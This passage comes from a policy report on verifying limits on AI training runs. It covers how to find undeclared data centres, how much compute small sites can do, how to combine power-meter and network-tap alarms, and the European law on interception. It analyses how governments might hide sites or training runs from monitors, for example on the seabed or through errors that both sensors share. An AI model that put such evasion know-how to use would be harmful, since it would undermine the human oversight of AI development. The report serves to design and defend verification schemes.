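There is no complete public list of the data centres where inspectors might install taps and meters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, companies publish the locations of some data centres, and directories gather others from permits and news articles, with varying accuracy.

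Epoch AI's list of AI data centres has grown to 96 sites since September. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites account for 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%.

Much of the rest is probably at ordinary commercial sites that nobody has researched yet. Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and usually starts from news, rumours or existing databases. It also finds some by accident, as when its researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch accepts that it will miss some obscure sites, and that those under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. To find a site that nobody has mentioned in public, a verifier would have to look for physical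 signs of it.

### Searching satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists can identify cooling towers by their rows of large circular fans in images with a resolution of 50 cm. Substations and neat lines of backup generators also suggest a data centre. A warehouse may have an equally large roof, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges.

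Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these clues weaken as a site shrinks, using American building surveys to check how unusual each type of cooling is:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and 3% of smaller ones |
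| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings |

At 10,000 H100s, the building is small enough that a tall array of cooling towers beside it would look odd. At 1,000 H100s, the chillers look like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so even 3% of them would make a long list. At 100 H100s, everything fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

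Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW if nobody hides them. They base this on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are too few to show how often the program overlooks small sites. A program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the program's false-alarm rate, which matters just as much in a search of a whole country. If 1% of a million ordinary buildings looked like data centres, inspectors would have 10,000 addresses to visit.

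Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than deciding which images to examine. The Federation of American Scientists considers such images good for following construction at a known address but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Its report concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 MW because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres.

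Cost is part of the problem for independent researchers. Commercial satellite images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over the United States would cost around $140 million. A government could afford that, and the largest governments have their own satellites. Wasil and colleagues expect machine learning to help sort the images, as it already does in nuclear monitoring.

The best time to look for a data centre by satellite is during construction. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which gives a satellite many chances to photograph the foundations, steel frame and cooling plant. Once the site is running, its exterior changes little.

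Images are less useful for detecting extra chips at a site the verifier already knows. Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus, based on its cooling equipment, range from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity is 300 MW. The gap between the low and high estimates is 30 times the power of a 10,000-H100 site, so an undeclared hall with that many chips could easily go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a building's design to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

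Even an exact power figure would leave the amount of computing uncertain, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing per megawatt than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* supplements satellite images with regulatory filings and data on chip availability and efficiency. It estimates 237 MW of power and 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing.

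### Searching electricity records

A data centre's electricity use stays high around the clock, while offices and shops use much less at night. A verifier with access to utility records could therefore look for large, steady loads. Unlike a satellite search, this requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival government could block.

Steady loads are common, however. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines all have them. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Sites that draw 1 MW include cold stores, hotels and telephone exchanges. A 0.1 MW load is typical of a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of those.

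For data centres alone, Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim are only 70% confident in the first range. The range is probably too low because their data missed many Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. The estimate also predates most of the boom in AI construction. Epoch AI's 96 sites alone have 15.1 GW of capacity for computing equipment, an average of 157 MW each.

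The lower counts are small enough for inspectors to visit every site. If each team inspected two sites a week, 13 teams could visit 1,325 data centres in about a year. Visiting 30,000 in the same time would take about 300 teams, and they would still see only buildings that somebody had already labelled as data centres.

Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every site that uses an unusual amount of power, even if that means visiting every aluminium smelter. Meters fast enough to detect the regular swings in power use that training causes could reduce the number of sites to inspect.

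Sites that generate their own power don't appear fully in utility records, but their generators may be visible from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs of Colossus in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Checking both utility records and overhead images can therefore find sites that one method would miss, but both methods are less effective for smaller sites.

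### How much a small site could do

Whether it matters that a site escapes detection depends on how quickly it could complete a forbidden run. The times below assume H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, as in the first section:

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
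| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

At 50% of peak, which Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs, the times would be a fifth shorter.

A search that found every site with at least 10,000 H100s would be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP at single sites, because any smaller site would need more than eight years to reach it. It would not be enough to enforce the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which 1,000 H100s could reach in ten months. The limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose is even harder to enforce, since a container with 100 H100s could reach it, also in ten months. Their treaty requires registration at 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably detect.

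Small sites can also work together over the internet, so together they might exceed even a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone reacted, so inspectors would have to find the site before the run began.

### Sites that somebody is hiding

All these detection sizes apply only if the operator isn't trying to hide the site. If the operator is, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

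*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail one type of hidden site, a data centre on the seabed. It considers a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Submarine cables could supply the 150–200 MW needed, and the sea would cool the hardware. Satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but the source of the noise would be hard to identify.

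Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Technicians can't replace a faulty cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment.

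Construction would also be easy to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and most of the shipyards able to build large pressure vessels are well known. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government is more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another industrial site, but they don't dismiss the risk.

Those alternatives on land are harder to search for. Instruments that detect vibrations from pumps and fans could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Baker and colleagues point to suppliers as another source of leads, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

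Another approach is to estimate how many chips a government could hide in total. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China, if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

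That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper. If they all worked together, 20,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The post describes "substantial uncertainty" about hidden projects and differing intuitions within the team. But the estimate doesn't require an implausible number of missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025.

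Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres than the public research suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip figure comes from one open analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule it out for smaller sites. Agencies may have better sensors, and they can combine images with intercepted messages and human sources. However, a small site provides less evidence because it employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

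### Why smaller sites will matter more

As algorithms improve, an agreement's FLOP limit has to be lowered, so the search has to cover smaller sites. Better chips have a similar effect because they fit the same computing into a smaller building with less cooling.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that takes 10 MW today would take 1 MW in about five years. If, for illustration, better algorithms also halved the computing required every year, the same drop would take two years. A dangerous project could then quickly shrink from a size that satellites can detect to one that looks like a supermarket.

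Sending all new chips to monitored sites would leave hidden sites with ageing hardware, but their operators could still use better algorithms. Suppose a site with 1,000 H100s needs ten months to train a certain model today. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, then in three years the site could train an equally capable model in about five weeks, without new chips or changes to the building.

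Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban on such research could slow the decline. They also exclude gaming chips from their analysis, though they expect more training to become possible on them. Chip registries and searches for specialised data centres would miss many of these chips.

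## How would readings from many sites be combined into a finding?

No sensor described so far can establish a violation alone. A power meter detects a rhythm that harmless work can also produce, and a network tap produces hashes that mean nothing until someone checks the data behind them. A monitoring network would have to combine such readings from all known sites to reach a decision about one of them, preferably during the training run.

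### From sensor to inspection

No published design covers the whole process, but the published parts fit together into a chain of six links:

| Link | What it does | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures power or copies traffic | Someone replaces it or interferes with it | Sealed housing, duplicate sensors, random inspections |
| Signature and time | Identify the device and the moment of the reading | Someone with the signing key forges readings | A key that never leaves the sealed device |
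| Link to the analysis centre | Carries the readings | Readings go missing | Running summaries that expose gaps |
| Analysis centre | Compares readings from all sites | One error affects every site | Several parties repeat the analysis |
| Query to the operator | Asks for an explanation or for stored data | The operator stalls or lies | Deadlines, and hashes to check the answer against |
| Inspection | Checks the chips and records on site | Inspectors arrive too late or see too little | A right of access that the host can't refuse |

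A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a reading and a secret key. Anyone can check that the code matches the reading, but only someone with the key can produce it. A signature therefore reveals if someone altered a reading in transit, but not if someone deleted it. MIRI's system overview suggests that taps could also sign running summaries of all the hashes they have produced, so that a gap would be obvious. The overview leaves open how to secure the link itself and how to power the taps.

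A malicious tap could hide stolen data in the last digits of a precise timestamp, because those digits look random. In MIRI's design, the taps therefore send no timestamps, and the operator and the verifier each record when the hashes arrive.

If an operator switched off a node, the verifier would notice that its hashes had stopped arriving. But nodes also fail by accident. If 1,000 nodes each worked 99% of the time, about ten would be down at any moment. The two sides would have to agree how long a gap can last before inspectors visit.

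According to MIRI's overview, a query about a tap's records can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check outright. If re-running the declared work gives a different output, the declaration may be false, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers doing the check disagree with one another, no result leaves the building, and the two sides investigate. The overview does not specify how they would investigate, which it treats as partly a political question.

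Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps when the evidence is ambiguous. The verifier would ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation.

### Protecting the nodes

The nodes sit in buildings the operator controls, so the operator has plenty of time alone with them. A tamper-evident housing shows marks if somebody opens it, but this helps only if inspectors check it. Baker and colleagues propose routine inspections of a random sample.

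In its overview, MIRI doubts that seals and cameras alone will be enough against a capable government in the near future. It assumes that the verifier also continuously monitors who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, using guards from different countries if necessary.

MIRI would build each tap from several simple devices with different supply chains and compare their outputs. Duplicating a single sensor protects against breakdowns, but not against design flaws or factory sabotage that affect both copies.

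Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, published plans for the devices. Each side could scan the devices and take a random sample apart to check that nobody has added anything. Publishing the plans lets outside experts find weaknesses but also helps violators look for them, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the best compromise may be to publish some details and keep others secret. MIRI's overview adds that a government could practise an attack on its own copy of the equipment, so the verifier might not learn of a weakness until long after somebody had used it.

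A compromised analysis centre could affect every site, whereas a compromised node affects only one. MIRI proposes using at least three separate sets of computers for the most sensitive work, which is re-running computations from the operator's data. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply one set, and no result would leave unless all the sets agreed. Any set could be rigged to block a result by giving a wrong answer. This would leak one bit of information, so the parties would also need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

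### The nuclear-test-ban network

The closest working precedent is the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect nuclear explosions. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes 337 planned facilities in 89 countries, about 90% of which are running. The full network has 170 seismic stations for measuring shock waves in the ground, 11 stations for sound in the oceans, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories.

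Every station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment housings detect tampering. CTBTO certifies each station, and local institutions then operate it under contract. The network did not fully cover the oceans until 2026, after one station was repaired, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

An analysis centre in Vienna processes the data and shares it with all states that have signed the treaty. CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* reports that governments had the time, location and magnitude of one North Korean test within two hours, and a detailed analysis within two days. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and within two weeks of the test a station in Canada detected raised levels of xenon-133, a radioactive gas.

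The CTBTO's staff report what the stations measured, and each government decides whether somebody broke the treaty. Rival governments might accept a joint AI monitoring centre more readily if it also had no power to rule on violations. But sharing the data would be harder, because detailed readings from a data centre could reveal a company's business, while seismic readings contain no trade secrets. If the centre shared only alarms and hashes, governments could not fully repeat its analysis.

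A recent dispute shows how this division of labour works when the evidence is weak. In February 2026, US officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events in the area that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which CTBTO (2026) puts at roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. These events were far smaller, so CTBTO said this data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

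A US official who had studied readings from a station in Kazakhstan saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. China called the allegation of a nuclear test "entirely unfounded". *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) sets out three possibilities: the test was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened.

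An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so, according to the CTBTO. An AI monitoring network would face the same kind of dispute over any training run close to its detection limit, so it would need working inspections from the start.

### Where the comparison breaks down

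The shock wave from a nuclear explosion travels through rock into other countries, and nobody can stop it. The monitoring station in Kazakhstan is 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nor. AI training produces no comparable signal. The heaviest network traffic stays inside the building, and batteries can smooth the swings in power before they reach the grid. A network for monitoring AI training therefore needs sensors at every site, with the operator's cooperation, whereas 337 facilities are enough to monitor the whole planet for nuclear tests.

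If the only tap at a data centre fails during a training run, the data it misses can't be recovered from a distant station. In seismic monitoring, losing one station seldom matters much, because several can record the same explosion.

The test ban also has a simpler rule. It forbids all nuclear explosions, so xenon from a fresh explosion is close to proof of a violation. An AI agreement would probably permit a lot of training, so a verifier who detected a run would still have to find out how much computing it used and whether somebody had approved it. No single measurement can establish both.

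### Why independent layers matter

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must check that operators did the work they declared, that this work follows the rules, that known sites do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared sites. A rational violator will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If a network would catch 99% of secret runs at known sites but only 30% of those at hidden ones, its detection rate against a determined government is about 30%.

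Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers, each of which could in principle do all four checks:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own records of their work | Undiscovered flaws in the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, with samples of the work re-run | Limited precision |
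| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues class methods that recognise training from the rhythm of its power use as supplements rather than a full layer of this scheme, because they are too coarse to complete any of the four checks. The layer based on physical sensors has to go further and show that declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

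Using several layers helps because they have different weaknesses. A flaw in a chip's security features might let an operator falsify the chip's records, but it would not change the readings of a meter outside the chip. Such flaws are common. Intel reported that researchers found 55 in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, since somebody has to design and carry out any tampering, and that person might reveal it. This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

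MIRI's overview also calls for independence within the technical layers. A memory check could optionally be added to the taps. The verifier asks a machine for random pieces of data that the operator says it holds, and times the reply. A server's own memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two millionths of a second. The verifier could also fill the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. The memory check would catch data that never crosses a tap, but nobody has yet shown that a verifier can use a probe on the network to tell one server's memory from another's.

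The overview's long-term alternative to re-running work in a guarded facility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing the data. One published system takes about 13 minutes on an A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the site's requests broke the rules. The method would remove the need to trust the facility's computers, but reproducing the exact rounding of AI chips still takes too much computation to be practical.

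Even an uncertain chance of detection can deter a government that wants to keep its violation secret. MIRI's overview borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from discovery exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be at least 1.15 times the gain if the chance of detection is 87%, and at least five times the gain if the chance is 20%. The loss is smaller if the government can plausibly blame the evidence on a malfunction, so a network with many false alarms is a weaker deterrent.

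### A thousand sites and one hidden run

Suppose the network covers 1,000 sites and one operator is hiding a training run. Each day, the verifier starts a new power test at every site. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this test caught 87% of the best-concealed runs within a day and was designed to give a false alarm at no more than 0.1% of innocent sites.

The expected number of correct alarms is 1 × 0.87 = 0.87, and the expected number of false alarms is 999 × 0.001, or about 1. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore 0.87 / (0.87 + 1), or about 47%. Although the test flags very few innocent sites by mistake, the chance is this low because there are 999 innocent sites and only one guilty one.

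This result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is so low. The 95% confidence interval from the simulations extends to 0.44%. At that rate, only 17% of flagged sites would be true positives.

Suppose that each site also has a network tap, which, for illustration, detects 90% of hidden runs and gives false alarms at 1% of innocent sites. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the verifier can multiply their rates. Both would flag the guilty site with probability 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78. The expected number of innocent sites that both flag is 999 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01. A site that both flag is therefore guilty with probability 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.01), or about 99%.

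The verifier has to decide whether to act on one alarm or wait for both:

| Rule | Chance of catching the hidden run | Innocent sites flagged per day | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone | 87% | 1 | 47% |
| Either sensor | 99% | 11 | 8% |
| Both sensors | 78% | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring both alarms makes a finding much more reliable but misses more than a fifth of hidden runs. Acting on either alarm catches nearly all of them, but the verifier would have to investigate about 4,000 innocent cases a year. A reasonable compromise is to use the power meter to choose sites, and then check the tap's records for those sites. This has the same detection rate as requiring both alarms, but the verifier checks the records of about two sites a day instead of 1,000.

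### When both sensors make the same mistake

The 99% depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that some of the harmless activities that set off the power meter also set off the tap:

| Share of the meter's false alarms that the tap repeats | Chance that a site flagged by both is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 44% |

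In the bottom row, the tap never clears an innocent site. The result is slightly worse than with the meter alone, because the tap still misses one in ten real runs.

Large batches of inference, such as a company's overnight tests of a model, could easily cause such shared errors, because the chips' power use and the traffic between them may follow the same regular pattern. Repeating the power test the next day would not help if the company ran the same job every night.

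A better second check would be to re-run the declared work from the tap's records. If the company had declared its overnight test honestly, the re-run would reproduce the recorded output, and the verifier could clear the site. The re-run and the meter could still both be wrong for the same reason, for example if the same faulty software at the analysis centre handled both.

Both detectors can also miss a run for the same reason. The 99% detection rate for acting on either alarm assumes that a run hidden from the meter is no harder for the tap to detect than any other run. If every run that escaped the tap also escaped the meter, the rate would be 90%. An operator who knows both detectors would look for a form of training that evades both.

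### How long confirmation takes

The power test can raise an alarm quickly, but establishing the cause would take much longer. Against the most effective concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

The test-ban treaty gives an idea of the delays. It asks governments to try to clear up a suspicion between themselves, whenever possible, before requesting an inspection. Open Nuclear Network (2024) points out that these talks between governments have received far less attention than the sensors and inspections. According to CTBTO, inspectors must reach the border within six days of a request, and the host country can't refuse them. The inspection can continue for 60 days after its approval and may be extended by 70 more (CTBTO).

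Suppose an AI agreement copied the six-day limit and gave operators three days to answer a query. If the alarm came after one day, inspectors would arrive on day 10. A run on 10,000 H100s that needed 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would by then be about a third complete. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips would have finished a week earlier. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could have completed three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

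Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can usually speed up detection by checking more often, at a roughly proportional cost. But raising the alarm a few hours sooner helps little if the query and the political discussions take days. Inspectors who lived near the largest sites would probably save more time than faster sensors.

Switching off the chips during the investigation would stop a run early, but the verifier would need good evidence to demand it. Demanding it after every alarm from the power meter in the 1,000-site example would shut down an innocent site about once a day. Waiting for both sensors to raise an alarm would reduce this to about four times a year, as long as their errors were independent. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that refuse to run unapproved work, which would make the speed of detection less important. But making such chips tamper-proof is a major unsolved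 problem, and whoever controlled the approvals could abuse them.

If a run finishes before inspectors arrive, the verifier can investigate it later using the tap's hashes and the operator's stored data, perhaps with better software. This evidence could justify penalties, but by then the operator may have copied the finished model to a site the inspectors don't know about.

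## Who could lawfully install the nodes and read their data?

Before installing a node, a government must determine who may enter the site, whether the node would intercept private communications, whose trade secrets and personal data it would record, and whether the readings may leave the country. A tap that copies content raises all of these questions, but few apply to a power meter.

### Four legal questions

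Access is the simplest of the four if the owner agrees. If not, inspectors need a statute or a court order. Some readings don't require entry. A grid company can measure a site's power from its own substation, and an exchange can count the traffic on its own switches.

Interception law mainly protects people other than the data centre's operator, such as customers whose conversations cross its cables. The operator can agree to reveal its own work, but that doesn't count as consent from those customers. Germany's constitution protects both the content of a communication and its circumstances, including who contacted whom and when. Packet headers contain much of the information about those circumstances.

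A power reading can expose a trade secret, such as how busy a company's chips are, without identifying anybody. An internet address can lead to a particular customer, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that it can count as personal data if whoever holds it has a lawful way to identify the user. EU law lets companies disclose trade secrets when a statute requires it, so a parliament can override business secrecy more easily than privacy.

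EU law allows personal data in the readings to go to a foreign government or an international body only if the data remains protected there. Governments also may not want readings from strategically important sites to leave the country, even if the readings contain no personal data.

| Reading | Access to the site | Interception law | Secrets and personal data | Transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
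| Power | Often unnecessary | Does not apply | Shows how busy the operator is, but nothing about its customers | Mainly a commercial and security question |
| Traffic volume | The exchange or operator can count on its own equipment | Usually does not apply to totals | Some commercial information | Easy, since many exchanges already publish totals |
| Packet headers | Needs a connection to the switches or cables | Applies in Europe, and less strictly in the United States | Addresses can identify people and business partners | Needs privacy safeguards |
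| Hashes of content | Needs a tap on the cable | Probably applies, because the tap has to read the content to hash it | Very little, unless somebody guesses the text | Easier than content |
| Content | Needs a tap on the cable | Applies most strictly | Can reveal anything | Hardest to justify |

### Interception at the Frankfurt exchange

Litigation over sensors at an internet exchange has gone on in Germany for ten years. DE-CIX (2020) reports that government orders give the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, access to a significant amount of data at the DE-CIX exchange in Frankfurt. The orders are based on the G10 Act, which covers traffic between Germany and other countries, and the BND Act, which covers traffic that begins and ends abroad.

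DE-CIX sued over the G10 orders in September 2016 and over the BND Act orders in March 2018. On 30 May 2018, the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the first lawsuit, largely without examining the surveillance. It held that an exchange can't invoke the privacy of other people's communications. DE-CIX complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, where the case was still pending two years later. An exchange that objected to an AI monitoring node might do no better if a statute required it to cooperate.

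On 19 May 2020, the Constitutional Court decided a separate complaint from journalists' and civil-rights organisations. It ruled that the secrecy of telecommunications also protects foreigners outside Germany, and that central parts of the BND Act were unconstitutional. Parliament had until the end of 2021 to correct them. Bulk interception means collecting traffic without suspecting anyone in particular. The court accepted it as an exceptional power for foreign intelligence, available only to an agency with no operational powers of its own. The agency must also filter out domestic communications, limit what it collects and accept independent checks.

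This reasoning would not cover a body that monitors AI companies and can order them to switch off their chips. Such a body would enforce rules inside the country, so parliament would have to create a separate legal basis for it. A vague one would not last long. According to the German government's 2021 bill, the BND intercepted foreign traffic until 2016 under a general clause describing its tasks. Parliament has since had to rewrite the rules three times.

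The latest rewrite follows a ruling of 8 October 2024, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024), which found the BND's power to search traffic between Germany and other countries for cyber threats partly unconstitutional. The judges criticised how the BND handled domestic communications and wanted full-time overseers instead of the existing commission. They let the old rule continue under conditions until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

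### The reform of November 2026

The Bundestag passed a new law on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, as the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records. Besides meeting the court's deadline, the government wanted to depend less on foreign agencies, whose tips had helped prevent several terrorist attacks, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The law is not yet in force. Pressecop24's *NACHRICHTENDIENST-REFORM* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has until 18 December to respond, and that the law should take effect on 31 December.

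The BND will be able to store intercepted data before anyone has looked through it. The government's bill allowed six months for content and up to 12 for metadata (the record of who communicated with whom and when), according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts beraten* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten*, published after the vote, gives six months for content but 13 for metadata. The six-month limit looks firm, but late amendments may have added a month to the metadata limit.

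It is less certain how much traffic the BND may collect at an exchange. According to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a German civil-liberties organisation, the draft of July 2026 lowered the limit from 30% to 15%, but the percentage applied to the capacity of all telecommunications networks, not to their actual traffic. The Frankfurt exchange has a capacity of more than 200 Tbps and had carried about 13 Tbps on average over the previous year. Fifteen per cent of its capacity would be at least 30 Tbps, more than twice its average traffic. Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, objected that the draft dropped the G10 Act's own volume limit and its list of permitted purposes.

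Some of these criticisms may not apply to the law as passed, because the governing parties added 97 pages of amendments shortly before the vote. According to taz's *BND und Verfassungsschutz* (2026), they enlarged the independent council that oversees the intelligence services from six members to twelve, rather than the planned nine. They also gave confidential conversations with an AI the same protection from surveillance as conversations between people. This protection matters for taps at data centres, because almost everything a site running a chatbot sends out is conversation with an AI.

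Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that experts still expect the reform to lead to another case before the Constitutional Court. The reform may be vulnerable because it lets the BND act on what it learns, for example by disabling the servers of foreign state hackers. In 2020, the court accepted bulk interception partly because the agency had no such powers.

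Even if the law survives, it would be a poor basis for monitoring AI training. The BND is not normally allowed to collect purely domestic communications, so if a storage company in Frankfurt sent training data to a data centre near Berlin, the BND would have to discard the record. Filters also can't separate domestic from foreign traffic perfectly. DE-CIX's operator once pointed out that a filter with 99.9% accuracy would still mislabel several million connections a day.

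### The Swiss judgment and the European standard

A Swiss court went further than the German courts and ruled that a whole system of cable interception must end unless parliament fixes it. The Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025) explains the judgment of 19 November 2025. The Swiss intelligence service collects cross-border traffic from cables and radio links and searches it for chosen terms. The association Digitale Gesellschaft, several journalists, a lawyer and other individuals asked the courts to stop the practice.

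The complainants could not prove that the service had read their messages. Switzerland's highest court had already decided that they didn't need to, because the service collected so much traffic that it might process theirs. For the same reason, almost any internet user in the country could sue over an exchange node used for AI monitoring.

The Federal Administrative Court then compared the Swiss system with the standards of the European Court of Human Rights, which allows bulk interception under certain conditions. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European court emphasised three safeguards. An independent body must approve the interception beforehand, an independent authority must supervise it throughout, and people must have an effective way to challenge it afterwards.

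The Swiss system had clear enough rules and approval from an independent court, but inadequate supervision and remedies for the people affected. The law also didn't ensure that the service used only relevant and accurate data, or protect journalists' sources and lawyers' communications. The ruling gave parliament five years to correct these faults, or the interception must stop, although the parties could still appeal. Parliament was revising the intelligence law in May (Schweizer Parlament, 2026).

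*Big Brother Watch* is also relevant to packet headers. The European court did not accept that collecting data about communications is necessarily less intrusive than collecting their content, because such data can reveal a person's contacts, movements and habits. But it considered collecting traffic and discarding most of it at once a fairly minor interference, which becomes more serious as analysts select, read and keep the data. A node that discards nearly everything within seconds would therefore be easier to defend than one that stores samples for months.

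The court also set conditions for sharing. A government may pass intercepted material to another country only if it collected the material lawfully and the recipient can protect it from abuse. An international analysis centre would struggle to meet the second condition if it gave every member government the same packet samples, since some members would have weak privacy laws, but it could share power readings much more easily.

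The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and all EU members, but not the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI training.

### The United States and China

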